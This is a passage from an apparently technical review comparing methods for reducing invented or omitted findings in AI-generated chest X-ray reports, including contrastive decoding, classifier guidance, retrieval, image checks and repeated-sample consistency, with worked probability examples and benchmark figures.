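| Mild | baseline | 0.353 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.255 |
| Mild | dual-loop | 0.411 | 0.298 | 0.321 | 0.269 |
| Severe | baseline | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.275 | 0.269 |
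| Severe | dual-loop | 0.323 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.275 |

Label F1 rose by 0.030 on mild images but only 0.002 on severe ones, where improvement is most needed. The gain on mild images came mostly from precision, which suggests fewer invented findings. The size of the precision gain is uncertain because the paper's table gives the new precision as 0.411, while its text gives 0.461. The table is probably right, because its figure is more consistent with the other rows. In those rows, label F1 is 92% to 95% of the F1 calculated directly from precision and recall. The new result would be at 93% with a precision of 0.411 and 89% with 0.461.

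The gain of 0.030 may be real, because both versions of the model wrote reports on the same 515 mild images, which makes the comparison more precise than one between different patients. A difference of 0.002 is too small to count as an improvement.

Lost information may partly explain the weak result on severely degraded images. Training can help a model use the evidence that remains, but it can't restore a lung base that the image cut off. There must be another cause too, because the method made equally little difference on standard images, where evidence is plentiful.

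It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from gradient agreement. The baseline may not have been trained on the poor images, in which case some of the gain could come from adding them. A comparison with a model trained on the same images without gradient agreement would settle this.

### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses each word. The model computes the probability of every candidate word twice, once from the X-ray and once from an altered copy with some of the evidence removed. A word that is equally probable both times probably comes from the language prior, so the method lowers its score:

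score = (1 + α) log p(word | X-ray) − α log p(word | altered X-ray)

Here α sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose α is 1 and the model has written "there is a small". "Effusion" has a probability of 0.60 with either image, while "pneumothorax" has 0.35 with the X-ray and 0.05 with the altered copy. The scores are log(0.60²/0.60) = log 0.60 for "effusion" and log(0.35²/0.05) = log 2.45 for "pneumothorax". The model therefore writes "pneumothorax", although "effusion" was more probable before the subtraction.

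Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, applied this to the report generator LLaVA-Rad by blacking out the part of the X-ray relevant to the text. They also had the model write the report in eight separate categories, such as the pleura or the heart and vessels, because they had found on 100 random X-rays that attention to the image declined as the report got longer. An early mention of an enlarged heart could then lead the model to add pulmonary edema, because the two often occur together.

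To keep the subtraction from producing odd words, the method considers only words at least half as probable as the most probable one. This also limits what it can correct. If the choice is only between "present" and "absent", the method can't choose a word whose probability is below one third, however strong the contrast is.

The main test used 912 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and the 55 labels of SRR-BERT. Label F1 was 62.12 for LLaVA-Rad, 62.51 for the full method, and 62.57 when the model wrote each category separately without the subtraction. Adding the subtraction to an ordinary single-pass report lowered label F1 to 59.98. The subtraction therefore did not improve label F1, although it raised the RadGraph score from 27.31 to 27.96 when the model wrote category by category.

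Srivastava and colleagues also had unusually good masks for this test, derived from radiologists' eye movements and markings on the same images. A hospital wouldn't have these for a new patient. In a second test on a collection without such markings, a detection model drew the boxes, and the full method raised label F1 from 79.84 to 83.79. The researchers didn't separate the results of either test by image quality.

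### Why the contrast should weaken on a poor image

No experiment here tests this directly, but the earlier example with priors and likelihood ratios suggests what would happen. Assume that the altered image leaves the model with only its prior. The X-ray multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and the contrastive formula then gives:

new odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + α)

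The method keeps the prior and, with α at 1, squares the evidence from the image. The table shows how this changes the probability that the model assigns to a finding.

| Patient | Likelihood ratio | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, clear image | 10 | 84% | 98% |
| Effusion, poor image | 1.5 | 45% | 55% |
| Effusion, almost unreadable image | 1.1 | 37% | 39% |
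| No support device, poor image | 0.8 | 58% | 52% |
| Normal heart that looks enlarged | 4 | 61% | 86% |

The method recovers the effusion on the poor image but does very little on the almost unreadable one. If the image contains no evidence, the likelihood ratio and its square are both 1, so the model writes exactly what it would have written from its prior. The subtraction doesn't quite prevent the invented support device either.

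The error in the last row is more worrying because contrastive decoding strengthens it. When a shallow breath makes a normal heart look large, the misleading appearance comes from the image, not from the prior. The method can only separate text that depends on the image from text that doesn't, so it cannot detect whether the image is misleading.

Visual contrastive decoding, an earlier version of the method, has a related problem because its altered copy is a deliberately distorted image. If the hospital's X-ray is already noisy, the two inputs are more alike and there is less to subtract. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested visual contrastive decoding on MAIRA-2 in *CCD*. On ordinary MIMIC-CXR images, it raised label F1 from 10.57 to 15.47 but slightly lowered the RadGraph score, from 16.23 to 15.90.

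### Guidance from a classifier

Zhang and colleagues proposed clinical contrastive decoding (CCD), which guides the generator with a separate classifier that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings. In the first of its two stages, CCD lists the findings with a probability above 50% in an extra prompt, then averages the word scores obtained with and without that prompt rather than subtracting one set from the other.

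The second stage adjusts the words that name each finding, using the classifier's probability s:

adjustment = ½ × log(s / (1 − s))

The method caps the logarithm at ±log 10, so an adjustment can multiply a word's odds by at most √10, or about 3.2. If the classifier gives an effusion a 90% probability, the odds of the word "effusion" triple, and at 50% they stay the same.

On MIMIC-CXR, CCD raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph score from 16.23 to 19.01 and its label F1 from 10.57 to 16.02. These relative gains are large, but the starting scores were very low. Sharma and colleagues had reported a label F1 above 40 for MAIRA-2 on the same test split. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues also gave MAIRA-2 only a single frontal image, so CCD may partly be compensating for missing inputs.

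Adding text to the prompt can also make a report less accurate. In a separate experiment with LLaVA-Med, Zhang and colleagues added the "comparison" section of the original report, which often refers to earlier scans, and the model's F1 for pleural effusion fell from 54.24 to 41.84. CCD's first stage relies on the same sensitivity to the prompt, so a wrong label from the classifier could easily end up in the report.

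*LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the classifier inside the generator and uses no altered image or subtraction. Fourteen small networks each learn to recognise one finding from the image encoder's output. LEAD weights each network's internal features by the probability of its finding, combines them and passes the result to every layer of the language model. At each layer, a learned gate controls how much this signal affects the next word.

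On the CheXpert Plus collection, LEAD raised the label F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.274 to 0.346 and its GREEN score from 0.210 to 0.235. Listing the classifier's findings in the prompt gave only 0.291 and 0.218, so the internal connection seems to matter. Smaller models gained much less. With 2 billion parameters, label F1 rose from 0.236 to 0.242.

A model with better scores can still invent details. In one sample report that Yang and colleagues chose to illustrate LEAD's improvements, the model correctly adds an enlarged heart and a small effusion, but it also describes the "interval removal" of a neck catheter, which isn't in the radiologist's report.

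CCD and LEAD both depend on a classifier that receives the same poor X-ray as the generator, so it can't supply evidence that the image has lost. The classifier might extract the remaining evidence more efficiently, which would help on moderately poor images, but neither paper sorts its main results by image quality. A classifier can also report findings from an image that contains no evidence, as Lotfinia and colleagues found with pure noise. Such an error would make CCD or LEAD more likely to invent a finding.

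### Reports from similar cases

Another approach is to find earlier X-rays that resemble the patient's and give the generator their reports. This can help with rare findings, but the retrieved reports describe other people.

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested retrieval on 100 MIMIC-CXR examinations with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model. For each X-ray, a program searched 400 other examinations for the three most similar images, and the model received the reports for those images along with the X-ray. In a third condition, the model received reports chosen to conflict with the patient's findings.

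| Condition | Reports with an unsupported finding | Omission rate | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 32% | 80% | 0.201 |
| Image and similar cases | 80% | 74% | 0.402 |
| Image and conflicting cases | 98% | 78% | 0.043 |

With similar cases, label F1 doubled, but the share of reports containing an unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. Fan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their specialised generator.

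Most of the new errors came from the retrieved text. In 76% of reports, the model stated a finding that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's own. Idoko and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by coincidence by comparing the retrieved reports with those the model had generated from the image alone, and found an overlap in 18%. When given similar cases, the model also copied whole phrases, including "right breast is absent". In 95% of these reports, it used at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that were absent from the patient's own.

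Normal patients were especially at risk. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without a labelled abnormality, at least one of the three retrieved cases was abnormal. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to a similarity measure that reflects anatomy and imaging technique more than disease. That would be a serious problem for poor images, because a rotated, underexposed bedside X-ray would tend to retrieve other bedside X-rays, whose patients often have tubes and effusions. If the three cases came from patients like those in Zhu and colleagues' severely poor group, 63% of whom have support devices, at least one would have a device about 95% of the time. The model would then receive text about a device when the image provides the least evidence to contradict it.

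The 24 cases are weak evidence for this explanation because chance alone could produce a similar number. In the test set, 72% of examinations were abnormal. If the 400 searchable cases had the same mix, three cases picked at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time, or for about 27 of the 28 normal patients. On that assumption, the search did slightly better than chance at finding normal cases. Idoko and colleagues did not report the actual mix or measure the effect of anatomy or acquisition separately.

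The sample is also very small. Even if all 28 X-rays were independent, the 95% interval around 24 out of 28 would run from about 69% to 94%. The whole test set comes from only 27 patients, so the real uncertainty is greater. A larger collection would probably contain closer matches, and a specialised generator might copy less.

A stricter similarity threshold is unlikely to solve the problem. The closest match always scored between 0.860 and 0.979, and even in the most similar quarter of cases, 84% of reports contained unsupported findings. Selecting retrieved reports by their findings worked better, cutting the average number of unsupported findings in the retrieved text from 2.18 to 0.84 per patient without losing any useful coverage. But this selection used the patient's true labels, which a hospital would not have. A classifier would have to estimate them, and it would probably be least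 accurate on poor images.

### Checking the image before writing

A system can also check whether the image is usable before it releases any text. The simplest checks use brightness and size. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) excluded X-rays smaller than 256 by 256 pixels and those with an average pixel value below 10 or above 240, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. These limits would catch an almost black image, but not one that cuts off the top of a lung.

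In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate check for mirages, but they tested it on question answering, not on reports. Their 19,004 samples come from ten collections, five of them medical or biological. They paired each question with its correct image, a wrong image from the same collection, a wrong one from another collection, and a black image.

The detector uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP divides the image into patches and processes them in successive layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. With the right image, this average tends to rise in the later layers. The detector combines the rise with the overall match between question and image into one score, and blocks the answer if the score is too low.

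Without the detector, the 14 models in the study answered 57.3% to 75.0% of all samples when they should not have. The maximum possible was 75%, because three of the four conditions have no valid image. With the detector, the figure fell to 7.5%, so about one in ten invalid images still got through. The detector put 83.5% of samples in the right category (related, unrelated or blank).

Asking the model itself to classify the image first also helped, but mainly for stronger models. It reduced the rate from 57.3% to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and only from 73.9% to 60.7% for Gemma3-4B.

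These results provide little evidence about degraded scans. The "blank/noise" category contains only black images, so Miah and colleagues did not test real noise, blur or cropping. On the chest X-ray questions of ReXVQA, the detector performed almost exactly at chance in distinguishing the right patient's image from another patient's (AUC 0.497). A blurred X-ray of the right patient should be at least as hard to detect, since it does match the question.

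The check is even weaker for report generation, because the prompt is usually the same for every patient. "Describe the findings" matches any chest X-ray equally well, whether or not the lung bases are visible. The detector could stop a generator from writing a report on a black image or a photograph, but it cannot identify which parts of a chest X-ray are readable.

### Comparing repeated reports

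After writing a report, the system can check it by generating several reports from the same image and flagging any finding that appears in only some of them. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

Miah and colleagues tried to detect wrong images using semantic entropy across 11 sampled answers per question, but the AUC was only 0.606. Comparing answers to reworded questions did worse, at 0.550. They explain that the fault lies in the input, and the generated text can't reveal evidence that the input never contained. The task was again question answering, and the study tested whether these methods could detect a wrong image, not whether they could detect a particular wrong finding.

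The method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If a model states a false finding with probability q in each report, and the reports are independent, the chance that k reports all contain it is:

probability of full agreement = q^k

The invented support device in the earlier example had a probability of 58%. At that probability, ten reports would all include it only 0.4% of the time, so the check would nearly always flag it. At 99%, all ten would include it 90% of the time. A strong language prior can produce such agreement without an image, as it did in Claude Opus 4.7's melanoma diagnoses in Vohra's experiment. If the generator always chooses the most probable word, all ten reports are identical and the check is useless.

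Averaging has the same limit. Yang and colleagues trained their triage classifier by sampling five reports per X-ray and averaging the predictions based on them. This reduces the effect of random differences between reports, but any error that all five share remains in the average.

Repeated omissions are even harder to notice, because if every report leaves out a pneumothorax, there is no statement to compare. The check can also flag a correct finding, since a real but faint effusion may appear in only half of the reports. Deleting the effusion from those reports would introduce an omission into some that were correct.

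### What withholding costs

Making a generator more cautious will usually reduce invented findings but increase omissions. CWCD, for example, had higher precision than LLaVA-Rad (68.59% versus 65.48%) but lower recall (61.08% versus 63.38%). If those averages applied to 1,000 labels in the radiologists' reports, unsupported labels would fall from about 334 to 280, and omitted labels would rise from about 366 to 389.

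Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the findings. Removing 54 invented cases of mild atelectasis would not justify missing 23 cases of pneumothorax.

Withholding whole answers can discard much more. At one setting, Miah and colleagues' full detector let through only 50% to 63% of answers to questions paired with the correct image. Poor X-rays would probably trigger a cautious system more often, so the sickest patients could lose the most correct findings.

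The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Dual-loop training adds computation only during training. CWCD needs two passes for every word, in each of eight categories. The image detector added about 0.17 seconds to an answer that took 2.7 seconds. Generating ten reports takes roughly ten times the computation of generating one.

The text that replaces a withheld statement also matters. If a system deletes "small right effusion" and leaves a gap, the doctor may assume that the pleura is normal. If it substitutes "no pleural effusion", the report rules out an effusion that may be present. Miah and colleagues' system returns "I cannot answer based on the given image", which avoids inventing a finding but rejects the whole image, including any parts a radiologist could still describe.
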